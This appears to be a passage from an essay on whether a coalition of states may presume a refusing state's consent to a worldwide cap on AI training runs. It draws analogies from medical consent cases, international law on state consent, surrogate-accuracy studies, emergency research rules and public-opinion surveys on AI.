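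The appeal court upheld the award. Justice Robins, who wrote the judgment, agreed that without the card Shulman could have transfused her at once. But the emergency exception assumes that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help, and a doctor who knows that she has refused can't assume this. Robins thought that necessity explains the exception better than implied consent does, but held that both accounts need the same assumption. A coalition therefore can't escape a refusal merely by saying it relies on the medical doctrine of necessity and not on presumed consent.

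Shulman's lawyer argued that a refusal should count only if a doctor has first explained the risks in the particular emergency. Robins replied that Malette had written her instructions for exactly the circumstances in which nobody could advise her. Shulman would have been free to treat her if he had had evidence that the card did not express her wishes, but he could only speculate.

Robins also held that the state's interest in preserving life must generally give way to a competent patient's interest in directing her own life. He noted that the case did not involve protecting innocent third parties, and that a state may sometimes require people to undergo medical procedures to remove a threat to the community's health. A state's refusal of AI rules may well endanger other countries, so *Malette* can't settle whether the coalition may act for their sake. The case is relevant to the coalition's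 other claim, that the cap would save the refusing state's own people.

A doctor cannot get around a refusal by waiting for the patient to pass out. According to the LSU Law Center, treating her then would be battery, and a doctor who disagrees with a refusal should contest it when she makes it. Likewise, if a government refused the cap and later collapsed, the coalition could not treat the question as unanswered. The parallel is imperfect, because a new government may disagree with the old one far more than a patient disagrees with herself from one day to the next. But outsiders would have a weaker case for shutting down an abandoned training run if the fallen government had specifically considered and rejected that step.

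### A refusal from a patient who could speak

Marshall's rule about when a doctor may presume consent comes from *Shine v. Vega* (1999), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case in which the patient was awake and objecting. Catherine Shine was 29, had been asthmatic for most of her life and knew a good deal about her illness. In March 1990 she had a severe attack at her sister's apartment. She agreed to go to Massachusetts General Hospital on condition that the staff give her only oxygen.

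A blood test showed that Catherine was very sick. The emergency doctor, Jose Vega, wanted to intubate her, putting a tube into her windpipe so that a machine could help her breathe. She refused, and he agreed to try an oxygen mask first. Her sister telephoned their father, a doctor in England, who urged the staff to listen to Catherine. At about 7.40 she and her sister ran for the exit. A doctor and a security guard caught them, and Vega had her tied down by her arms and legs. A second blood test at about eight o'clock showed some improvement, but Vega had not read it and later testified that it would not have changed his mind. The intubation began at about 8.25, about forty-five minutes after the staff had tied her down. She left hospital the next day.

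The trial judge told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency, and the jury found for Vega and the hospital. The supreme court set the verdict aside. It held that the emergency exception cannot override a refusal by a patient capable of consenting, even if the doctor is convinced that the patient will die without treatment. The jury should have decided whether Shine was capable and, if not, whether the staff could have asked her family.

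The court ordered a new trial and did not find Vega liable. He had testified that Shine was too confused to decide, and he treated her refusal and her attempt to leave as signs of confusion. The court accepted that a doctor may consider a refusal of life-saving treatment when judging capacity, but held that the refusal does not settle the question. The experts for Shine's father denied that there was an emergency, while the hospital's experts thought she would probably have died with oxygen alone.

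Shine's family said she had nightmares afterwards and swore never to go to a hospital again. In July 1992 she had another severe attack at home and did not want to go. Her brother called an ambulance once she was unconscious, and she died after two days of treatment. Her father claimed that the forced intubation had led to her death by making her afraid of hospitals. The hospital's experts denied that the intubation could have traumatised her in this way, and the supreme court did not decide who was right.

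If the father was right, overriding her refusal saved her from at most one attack and left her less willing to accept help with the next. The coalition runs a similar risk. It will probably need the state's help for decades, such as reports of accidents or warnings about dangerous models. A state forced to accept inspectors may hide its training runs and treat every later warning as a pretext.

### Refusals that leave room for doubt

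Some recorded refusals carry less force than Malette's card. In *Re T*, the English case of the woman who refused blood under her mother's influence, the judges told doctors to ask whether a patient meant her refusal to cover the circumstances that later arose, The Independent reported. Doctors should also check whether the assumptions behind the refusal were correct, according to the case summary *In re T*. If they are still unsure and the patient would suffer irreparable harm without treatment, they should go to court.

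The European Court of Human Rights' *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) sets out similar conditions. In an emergency, a refusal of life-saving treatment must come from someone who has capacity, decides freely and understands the decision's implications. It must also be clear and specific, and represent the patient's current position. If there are reasonable grounds to doubt any of this, doctors should make reasonable efforts to find out what the patient wants. If they still can't tell, the duty to protect life prevails.

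Those efforts failed in the case itself. The patient, a Jehovah's Witness, had registered a refusal of blood in 2017, and in 2018 she signed another at her local hospital. The hospital sent her to another in Madrid known for treating patients without blood. While she was on her way, the Madrid doctors told a judge by fax that she rejected "all types of treatment" and had said so only verbally. Neither statement was accurate. The judge, who did not know who she was, authorised whatever would save her life, and the surgeons transfused her without telling her about the judge's decision. The court held unanimously that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life.

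Less than two months later, the same court, the European Court of Human Rights, reached a different result in *Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024). Lindholm, a Jehovah's Witness aged 67, had fallen about two metres through a roof in September 2014. He was carrying a refusal of all blood transfusions, signed in 2012, and had turned one down while conscious in 2010. After the fall he was disoriented and then lost consciousness. His doctors tried other treatments for three days and transfused him only when they thought he would otherwise die. He died a month later from causes unrelated to the transfusion.

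Under Danish law, a refusal of blood binds doctors only if the patient makes it during the current illness, after a doctor has explained the consequences. Two of the three judges in a lower Danish court thought applying this rule to Lindholm violated his rights, because nobody had seriously doubted what he wanted. Denmark's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and the European court found no violation. European states may decide for themselves whether to make advance refusals binding. The rule in *Malette* is therefore not universal, and Shulman might well have won in Denmark.

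The Danish approach would help the coalition set aside an old or sweeping refusal. A government that announced years ago that it opposed global regulation of AI may never have considered a two-week halt to one dangerous training run. But Danish doctors may set aside an earlier refusal only because the patient can no longer confirm it, and a working government still can. If the coalition doubts that a refusal covers the present danger, it should explain the danger and ask again. If the government still refuses after seeing the new evidence, its refusal is the kind that would bind a doctor even in Denmark.

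On her card, Malette refused one procedure but accepted several alternatives. A doctor who wanted to respect the card would have used everything it allowed. Similarly, a state that rejects foreign inspectors has not necessarily rejected a limit on computing power.

### Consent in international law

The International Law Commission's position on presumed consent between states counts against the coalition. Its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts with commentaries* (2001) set out when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Under Article 20, an act does not wrong a state that has validly consented to it, provided the act stays within the limits of that consent. According to the commentary, the state must actually have expressed its consent, and other states may not presume it "on the basis that the State would have consented if it had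 been asked".

The coalition answered the state's protest by saying that the state's people would have agreed. Under Article 20, that reply would fail even if the state had never refused and the prediction were correct. International law is stricter here than medical law, which lets a doctor presume consent until there is reason to expect a refusal. One explanation is that states, unlike many patients, can nearly always answer. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

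Consent can be given through conduct, without words. In 1910 the Indian nationalist V. D. Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British recapture him. A tribunal held that Britain had not violated French sovereignty, because the gendarme's conduct implied France's consent.

The International Law Commission also says that consent can be invalid because the official who gave it lacked authority, or because another state obtained it by fraud, corruption or coercion. The Nuremberg tribunal denied that Austria had consented to Germany's 1938 annexation, and held that coerced consent would not have excused it anyway.

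The coalition plans to press the state until it agrees, but the law limits the kind of pressure it can use. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. If the state admits inspectors because the coalition threatened to bomb its data centres, the coalition can't rely on that agreement. Some governments wanted the convention to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the text in 1969 only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. An agreement obtained by withholding chips would therefore probably be legally valid, even if the state resented it.

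Valid consent also covers only the acts a state has agreed to. A state that lets another country's airliners cross its territory has not agreed to flights carrying troops, and a state that admits inspectors to count chips has not agreed to let them copy its models. If a state approves of an act only afterwards, it may lose the right to complain about it, but the commission treats this as a waiver, not as consent under Article 20. If the coalition acted in the hope that the state would later be grateful, it would be acting unlawfully in the meantime unless it had some other justification.

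### Besson's case for state consent

A sceptic could reply that this is only the current law, and that it may be a bad law. In *Against Consent* (2012), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that requiring every state's consent makes shared problems much harder to solve. A danger that could kill everyone looks like the best example of such a problem.

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, defends consent without claiming that states are like individual people. She starts from an apparent paradox. States disagree about nearly everything, yet international law is supposed to bind them only if they agree. Within a country, reasonable disagreement is usually a reason not to require everyone's consent, since otherwise nobody could legislate. She defines reasonable disagreement as disagreement among people who discuss a question in good faith and do their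 best to think it through.

Besson argues that the same fact supports the opposite conclusion between states. Moral and social differences are even greater across the world than within one country, and there is no world legislature in which people have an equal vote. Democratic states, however, answer to their own people, so requiring each one's consent gives each people an equal voice. In her view, a democratic state's lack of consent exempts it from a rule that may have authority over other states, but consent does not make international law valid or give it authority. Similarly, under customary international law, a state that persistently objects to a new custom while it is forming may avoid being bound by it.

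Besson's account would give the refusing state a strong defence if it is a democracy, because its officials' doubts are reasonable in her sense and its voters have no say over the coalition. But her account also partly weakens the medical comparison, because she rejects the usual analogies between state consent and individual consent. On her view, a state's refusal matters because of the people the state answers to, not because the state resembles a patient, so a dictatorship can't claim the exception on the same grounds.

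Besson also recognises limits. Consent must be free, fair and informed, and the exception must respect basic political equality. The coalition could argue that a state breaches political equality when it exposes people in other countries to a risk of death without giving them a vote on it. This is a serious argument, but it concerns the claims of those people rather than what the refusing state would have agreed to.

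### What governments have objected to

No group of governments appears to have formally proposed a training cap with worldwide inspections, so no state has refused one. Several have objected to weaker or vaguer forms of international control, though not all to the same form.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, France and India, signed a nonbinding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's objection, unlike Vance's, was partly that the statement did too little, so a coalition that counted Britain among the opponents of AI safety would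 have misread its refusal.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. He was mainly objecting to who would make the rules. A day earlier President Trump had proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so his administration was not opposed to every form of international verification. But its objection went beyond rule-making, because in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing a UN scientific panel on AI that can assess evidence but cannot regulate anyone. The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

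China has accepted much of the diagnosis. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But the initiative also opposed exclusive groups of countries that obstruct others' development of AI, and using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. The coalition in the example is an exclusive group that withholds chips, so China would have grounds to reject it that are unrelated to whether AI is dangerous.

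Many lower-income states have mainly complained that nobody consults them on international rules, rather than refusing the rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. That year more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution in the General Assembly on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. A coalition that has never approached these states can't count their silence as a refusal, but it can't presume their consent either, because it could ask them.

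A refusal counts whatever the reason for it. A patient may turn down an operation because she doubts the diagnosis, dislikes the treatment or distrusts the surgeon, and in each case the surgeon must not operate. But the reason affects what the coalition should do next. If a government doubts the danger, the coalition needs better evidence. If it thinks the cap too costly, it might accept a narrower or shorter one. And if it distrusts the coalition, it might accept the same cap under different management, just as a patient who refuses an operation from one surgeon may agree to it from another.

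### The cap as a refusal of treatment

The comparison with emergency medicine assumes that AI is the injury and the cap is the treatment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reverses these roles in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The condition is ordinary human mortality, which a superintelligence might treat by curing diseases and slowing or reversing ageing.

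A simple calculation of Bostrom's shows how much risk such surgery might justify. Suppose people now have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the chance that building it kills everyone at once. Building it then increases people's expected remaining years if

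(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, treats every extra year as equally valuable, and assumes that a superintelligence that does not kill us would almost abolish death from disease and ageing. Any of these assumptions could be rejected. Bostrom's more detailed models relax some of them and include progress in safety research. In these models, the best course is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, so he is not arguing against every limit.

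Someone could refuse the cap because they want to live. An old or seriously ill person might accept a considerable risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, as a patient with a fatal tumour accepts a dangerous operation. So the coalition can't infer from people's wish to survive that they would agree to a cap.

However, a patient who chooses risky surgery risks only her own life. A state that builds a superintelligence risks everybody's, including the lives of people who have refused. If the coalition can't presume that the state's citizens would accept the cap, the state can't presume that the rest of the world would accept the risk.

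### When a government and its people disagree

So far the government's refusal has counted as the whole country's. But the coalition may believe that the people want the cap and their government is blocking it. It could then argue that the people are the real patient and have not refused, and that overriding the government is only ignoring an unhelpful relative.

In *Malette* the relative and the patient agreed. Robins treated the daughter's objection as merely confirming her mother's wishes, and declined to say what effect a relative's refusal would have on its own. But if Jehovah's Witness parents refuse blood for a young child who will die without it, judges in many countries will overrule them and authorise the transfusion. The coalition could say that a government which refuses the cap is likewise risking other people's lives. This is a better parallel than the unconscious patient, but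 most citizens are adults with views of their own, and a court, not a rival family, overrules the parents.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about humanitarian intervention, the use of force to protect people in another country. In *Humanitarian Intervention, Consent, and Proportionality* (2010), Jeff McMahan considers the consent of the people to be rescued. A government that is massacring a minority can hardly refuse rescue on the victims' behalf, because it is attacking them. But the victims' own attitude still seems important. They may fear that an invasion will kill more of them than it saves, or they may prefer to fight for themselves.

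A government that declines the training cap is not attacking its people in this sense. It may be exposing them to a terrible risk, but it faces the same risk and may believe it is acting for their benefit, so its refusal is harder to dismiss than a murderous regime's.

Even if outsiders look past the government, it is unclear how they should combine what the people want. Jonathan Parry discusses this problem in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017). Many people think it would be wrong to defend someone from an attack if he competently refuses to be defended, but a group can't consent or refuse as a single individual can.

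Suppose six million people in the refusing state want the cap and four million don't. The coalition can't protect the six million without imposing the cap on the four million. Requiring everyone's agreement seems absurd, because a single objector could then deny protection to millions who want it. If a majority were enough, the coalition would have to explain why that majority's wishes entitle foreigners to coerce the minority. A majority can normally bind a minority within a country because they share institutions in which the minority can argue, vote and perhaps win next time, but the four million have no such standing in the coalition.

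International lawyers have mostly dealt with divided countries by asking who may speak for the state. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, governments disputed whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government. According to the International Law Commission, such questions depend on international rules about how a state expresses its will, as well as on the state's own law.

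A coalition that thinks a ruler has no right to refuse can seek consent from someone with a better claim to give it. Adama Barrow won the Gambia's presidential election in December 2016, but the defeated president, Yahya Jammeh, refused to leave office. Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help, and West African troops entered the Gambia. Jammeh went into exile within days. The intervening states had an election result and a request from the winner, so they did not have to guess what the Gambians would have wanted.

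The coalition has nothing like this in the training-cap example, where the refusing government holds office lawfully. If the country is a democracy, the refusal may still not reflect what voters think about the cap, because AI policy rarely decides elections. The government's opponents can campaign for the cap and accept it if they win. Until then, the refusal comes from the only people voters have authorised to decide.

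## How well agreement can be predicted

If the coalition sets aside the government's refusal and insists that it knows what the people would say, it is making a prediction, as a doctor does when he presumes that an unconscious patient would agree. Researchers have often compared predictions about patients with the patients' own answers, and even people who know the patient well are frequently wrong.

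### How often relatives are right

When a patient cannot decide, doctors commonly ask a spouse or grown-up child what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of these surrogates, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if the only possible answers are yes and no.

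Nobody can check a prediction with an unconscious patient, so the studies used imaginary cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three authors, gives the example of a major stroke that has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. Researchers asked patients whether they would want particular treatments in that situation, then separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. More than 90% of the 151 cases concerned treatment needed to save or sustain life.

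Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had already discussed treatment. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, such discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. The participants expected their partners to choose much as they did. Governments that already fear AI could easily make the same mistake about a foreign public, which they know far less well than people know their partners.

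High average accuracy can also hide who suffers from the mistakes. If 95 of a hundred unconscious patients who need blood would accept it, a doctor who always predicts acceptance will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about any of them. But all five mistakes will fall on people who would have refused, such as Enoch's Christian Scientist, and they are the only patients whose treatment would have changed if someone could have asked. Similarly, a coalition that is usually right about what populations want could still be wrong about most of the populations that object.

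### Computer predictors

Some bioethicists hope that computers can predict a patient's choices better than relatives can. A "patient preference predictor" would take facts about a patient, such as age, religion and diagnosis, and use surveys of similar people to estimate what the patient would choose. In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing.

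A predictor that relies on surveys will probably do worst with patients who differ from others in their group. A language model might detect an individual's unusual views, but it can also add its own biases. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study of language models for clinical use, reports that the models differed in their default values and in how much they responded to information about what a patient wanted. The study did not test whether the models could predict a patient's choice, and it used only English prompts and American clinical norms.

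If a coalition asked a language model whether a foreign population would accept the training cap, it would be hard to tell how much of the answer reflected the population's views rather than the model's defaults. The refusing state would have more reason to doubt the answer if one of the coalition's companies had built the model.

### Research without consent

The bleeding patient needs a transfusion, which is a proven treatment. Nobody has tried a worldwide training cap, so in that respect it is more like an experimental drug. American law has a separate rule for testing emergency treatments on patients who can't agree to take part.

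The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced the rule in 1996. Doctors had adopted many emergency treatments without adequate trials, partly because the patients could not consent to take part. Later trials showed that some standard treatments were useless or harmful. So a doctor who presumes that a patient would want the usual treatment, because the patient wants to live, can be mistaken about whether the treatment will help.

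eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the US government's online text of the rule, sets out what an ethics committee must establish before a trial begins. The patients' lives must be in danger, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit. The treatment must have to start before researchers could feasibly get consent from a patient's legal representative. There must also be no reasonable way to identify in advance the people who are likely to need it.

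Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where the patients will come from. They must publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits, before the trial starts and the results after it ends. An independent committee monitors the data. The researchers must try to reach each patient's legal representative in the time available or, failing that, a relative who can object. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as they can, and the patient may leave it without penalty.

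The training cap would not qualify. The coalition knows which states have large data centres, so it can ask them in advance. A state that tried to leave the scheme would also be penalised, by losing its access to chips and markets.

Consulting a community also doesn't amount to getting its consent. Under the FDA's guidance, a community cannot consent on behalf of its members, and merely informing elected officials is not enough consultation. If a religious group objects, the ethics committee can recommend excluding the group's members. If a whole community objects strenuously, the committee may decide that the trial should not take place there. A coalition following this rule would hold public discussions in the refusing state before acting and would have to be willing to abandon the cap there if people objected strongly enough.

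### What patients thought afterwards

Several research teams have asked patients who took part in such a trial, or their surrogates, how they felt about it. *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research* (Scicluna, Biros and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 317 people after a trial of drugs for prolonged epileptic seizures. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports 93 telephone interviews about a trial in which air ambulance crews gave plasma to badly injured patients. Trauma News reports that a third team interviewed 85 patients or surrogates from a trial of progesterone for brain injury.

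| Source | Attitude to having taken part | Attitude to enrolment without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Scicluna and colleagues | 90% glad or neutral, 10% not glad | 27% objected |
| Campwala and colleagues | 90% glad | 88% accepted it in their own case |
| Trauma News | 84% positive | 78% accepted it in their own case |

A smaller study of a cardiac-arrest trial, *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (2026), had similar results. Of 32 survivors and relatives, 81% supported asking for consent later or not at all.

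So a doctor who predicted that these patients would approve would usually have been right. But in the epilepsy trial, many more people objected to the lack of consent than regretted taking part. Someone can be glad of a treatment and still think the doctors should have asked first. This is close to Enoch's distinction between a person's deep commitments and their final say.

Black participants in the epilepsy trial were also more likely to object to enrolment without consent (36%, compared with 23% of white participants). The survey doesn't show why, but American researchers have a history of experimenting on Black patients without their consent, most notoriously in the Tuskegee syphilis study. If that history is part of the explanation, predictions may be least reliable for the people with most reason to distrust whoever is making them. For the same reason, a coalition might struggle to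 predict whether countries where people remember foreign rule would agree.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the high approval rates. Campwala and colleagues interviewed only about a quarter of the surviving patients for whom they had accurate contact details, and 82 of their 93 respondents were white. Nearly half of the respondents did not remember being enrolled. None recalled hearing about the trial beforehand or knowing that they could request a bracelet to opt out, and 8.6% said they would have opted out if they had known.

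Their approval also depended on the trial's outcome. At first, 88% accepted their own enrolment without consent. This rose to 95% when the interviewer told them that plasma had reduced deaths, and fell to 80% when the interviewer asked them to imagine that the treatment had made no difference or done harm.

A successful cap might never win the approval it deserved, which would be awkward for a coalition that hoped people would be grateful later. People would see the delays and the inspectors but not the catastrophe the cap had prevented, so it would look much like a cap that had made no difference.

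### How the question changes the answer

Researchers also survey communities before these trials begin. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) compiles surveys of 42,448 people that researchers had submitted to the FDA for 27 trials. Of those asked, 86.5% approved of holding a trial in their community, 73.0% of being enrolled themselves, and 68.6% of enrolling a family member. Only 58.4% approved of research without consent in principle.

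Wording may explain part of the gap. Some surveys asked whether respondents would "want" to be in a study, and others asked whether they would "be okay with" it, which is much easier to agree to. But the surveys also asked different people, so wording may not explain all of it. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (2022), a review of trials that ask for consent only after treatment has begun, found acceptance ranging from 50% to 95.6% even in studies that reported positive views. The review also suggests that wording may explain the spread.

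Agreement also depends on the purpose of the research. In a 2022 South African survey, *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*, about half of respondents accepted enrolling patients who could not give permission and had no surrogate available. Agreement rose to 73% if the condition was life-threatening and the research would help future patients, but fell to 44% if the research could help only other people.

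Many people also have no settled answer to predict. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (2024) reports 17,206 survey replies about a blood transfusion trial. When asked whether they would want to be in the trial if they were severely injured and couldn't consent, 61% of respondents said yes, 15% said no, and 21% did not know.

The people surveyed may differ from those the trial will affect. Feldman and colleagues found that African Americans made up 16.7% of the people surveyed in the United States but 29.3% of those enrolled there. Men made up 43% of those surveyed and 66% of those enrolled. Groups with more African Americans or more men tended to approve less, so the surveys probably overstated how willing the eventual patients would have been.

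### What the public thinks about AI

Surveys of public opinion on AI have the same weaknesses, and most are about something much vaguer than a training cap. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), one of the broadest recent surveys, covers 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025 and surveyed two American samples of 3,605 and 5,023 that spring. It asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and whom they trusted to regulate it effectively.

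In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so a worried respondent might have been thinking of a lost job, fake videos or a child's homework. The answers therefore can't show how many people fear a catastrophe, let alone how many would accept a limit on computing power to prevent one.

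Opinion also changes quickly. Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in another Pew survey, of 5,119 American adults, nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly. That view is closer to the purpose of the cap, but 67% of the same sample distrusted the government to regulate AI. Someone who wants AI to slow down may also want American companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, or may want the slowdown to be voluntary.

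The coalition could fairly cite these surveys against any claim that the public is eager for unlimited AI development. In every country Pew surveyed, at most three in ten adults were mainly excited about AI. But unease about AI is a reason to ask people what they would accept, and many answers are possible besides the coalition's.

### Regulation by a foreign power

People who want more regulation usually have their own government in mind. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians, 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. If India refused the cap, many Indians might therefore side with their government.

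People trusted foreign regulators less. In the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The National (2025) adds that a median of 60% distrusted China. Pew Research Center also found that people generally trusted a foreign power's regulation more when they had a better overall opinion of that power. In Indonesia and South Africa, for instance, people viewed China more favourably than the United States and were also more likely to trust it on AI. Support for an inspection scheme could therefore depend on whose officials carried it out.

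Even these figures probably overstate support for foreign rules. A Kenyan who says she trusts the European Union to regulate AI effectively may mean only that it regulates AI well in Europe. To learn whether she would accept European inspectors in Kenyan data centres, pollsters would have to ask her directly, and preferably tell her what would happen if Kenya refused.

People who distrust their own government won't necessarily accept regulation by another. Only 22% of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI effectively, and when Pew asked about the EU, Greeks were also among its least trusting members. Greece has belonged to the EU since 1981 and Greeks vote in its elections, but they would have no vote in the coalition.

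### Predicting a population

The 68% figure measures how often someone who knows a patient correctly guesses that patient's answer to a specific medical question. It does not transfer directly to a state, because the coalition wants to predict what millions of strangers would decide together.

In one respect the coalition has the easier task, because a pollster can often predict a country's answer more accurately than a wife can predict her husband's. The coalition does not need to know what each citizen thinks, and individual errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. If 60% of a population would answer yes to a question, a random survey of 1,000 people will usually come within about three percentage points of that figure, so it will almost always identify the majority.

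But the pollster has predicted only how people would answer a survey. A country's decision on the cap would follow months of argument in which opponents could explain the drawbacks and the government could propose alternatives. People who said yes or no on the telephone might change their minds. Some respondents in a dictatorship will also say whatever seems safe. Pew's survey did not include China, so it can't show what people there think of the cap or of anyone who might impose it.

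Researchers who tested surrogates could compare each prediction with the patient's own answer. The coalition can't measure the reliability of its predictions this way, because no population has ever voted on a worldwide training cap. The closest it has to a test is that the state's elected government said no.

### Whether everyone wants to survive

A defender of the cap can reply that these surveys make agreement look harder to predict than it is. Doctors give transfusions without consulting opinion polls because they know that almost everybody wants to live. Almost everybody also wants to avoid an AI catastrophe, and the coalition can be more certain of that than a relative can be of a patient's views on ventilators.

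The reply is right about the aim. A few people want to die, and some religious believers may welcome the end of the world, but a prediction that a population wants to survive is about as safe as a prediction about human beings can be. The difficulty lies in getting from that aim to this particular cap. Someone who wants to survive will have good reason to accept the cap if they also accept five further claims:

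1. Advanced AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe.
2. Capping the computing power in training runs would substantially reduce that danger.
3. No less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. The protection is worth the lost growth and delayed medicines.
5. The coalition would run the inspections honestly.

For the bleeding patient, the matching claims are nearly all obvious. The bleeding is visible, transfusion works, nothing else will work in time, the patient loses little by it, and the doctor has no reason to cheat. Wanting to live is therefore nearly enough reason to accept the transfusion, except for patients with an unusual commitment against it. With the training cap, informed people who want to survive disagree about each of the five claims.

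Suppose the coalition predicts that the population would accept all five, and that each prediction is as reliable as a surrogate's. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one claim makes a mistake about another no more or less likely, the chance that all five predictions are right is

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.15.

The coalition would be right about all five only 15% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would need to be about 98% reliable on each.

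The errors would probably not be independent. Someone who distrusts the coalition is likely to doubt both its evidence and its inspectors, so if the coalition is wrong about one claim, it may well be wrong about others. When errors cluster, the chance of getting every prediction right goes up, but it can't exceed the chance of getting the least reliable one right. At 68% each, even perfect clustering would leave the coalition wrong about something nearly a third of the time. The surrogates' figure is only a stand-in, because nobody has measured how well coalitions predict populations, but it shows how quickly confidence can fall when agreement depends on several things.

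The surrogate studies also show that someone who wishes to survive may not want a life-saving treatment. Nearly all of their cases concerned such treatment, and surrogates still predicted patients' wishes wrongly about a third of the time. The patients often had to imagine surviving with a severe disability, so some may have doubted that such survival was worthwhile. The cap would not disable anyone, but a population might still reject the terms on which the coalition offers to protect it, especially if they included permanent inspection by a commercial rival.

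Colombian voters made a similar distinction in October 2016. Their government had negotiated a peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas after more than fifty years of war, and polls predicted that the public would comfortably approve it. Hardly anyone wanted the war to continue, but voters narrowly rejected the agreement. Many opponents objected to its light penalties for guerrillas and the seats in congress it guaranteed them. The government negotiated changes, and congress approved a revised agreement the following month. If the government had presumed consent because nearly everyone wanted peace, it would have been wrong about the vote and had much less reason to change the terms.

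## Limits on what may be done without consent

Suppose a state had no government to ask, a dangerous training run was hours from starting, and the coalition had good evidence that the people would want the run stopped. The emergency exception would then apply in close to its original form, but it would not permit much. A doctor may give an unconscious patient only the treatment that cannot wait, only for the condition that created the emergency, and only until the patient can decide. The doctor must also meet professional standards, and the patient can sue afterwards.

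### What a surgeon may add to an operation

Many cases on these limits involve a surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation the patient agreed to. Lytvynenko, Machovenko and Jurkeviča (2024), in *Negotiorum Gestio*, describe a Canadian example, *Marshall v. Curry* (1933). While repairing a man's hernia, the surgeon found a severely diseased testicle and removed it. The court held that he was justified. Chief Justice Chisholm accepted that the removal was necessary to repair the hernia and to protect the man's health, and possibly his life. He thought it would be a fiction to say the patient had agreed, but that the surgeon had a duty to act because nobody had foreseen the emergency and waiting would have been unreasonable.

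Another Canadian court reached the opposite result in *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949). Mrs Murray had a Caesarean section after a long labour, and her doctor found fibroid tumours in her uterus. He thought another pregnancy would be dangerous, so he tied her Fallopian tubes. According to Ruchi's *Murray v McMurchy*, the court held that the general consent form her husband had signed did not cover sterilisation. University Hospital Southampton's *The ear the tube and the testis* adds that her life was not in danger and that she could have chosen a separate operation later.

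Both surgeons found a disease they had not expected and acted honestly. Marshall's surgeon could not finish the agreed operation safely without removing the testicle. But Murray's disease would not have harmed her before she woke up, because the danger depended on a future pregnancy, which she could decide to avoid.

*Tabor v. Scobee*, the Kentucky case about infected Fallopian tubes, falls between them. Tabor's tubes were already dangerous, but removing them was not part of treating her appendicitis, and there was time to ask. Milliken added that if Tabor had come in to have her tubes removed and the surgeon had also taken out an inflamed appendix, he would probably have treated her consent as implied, because scientists generally considered the appendix useless and potentially dangerous. The patient's potential loss therefore matters as well as the danger.

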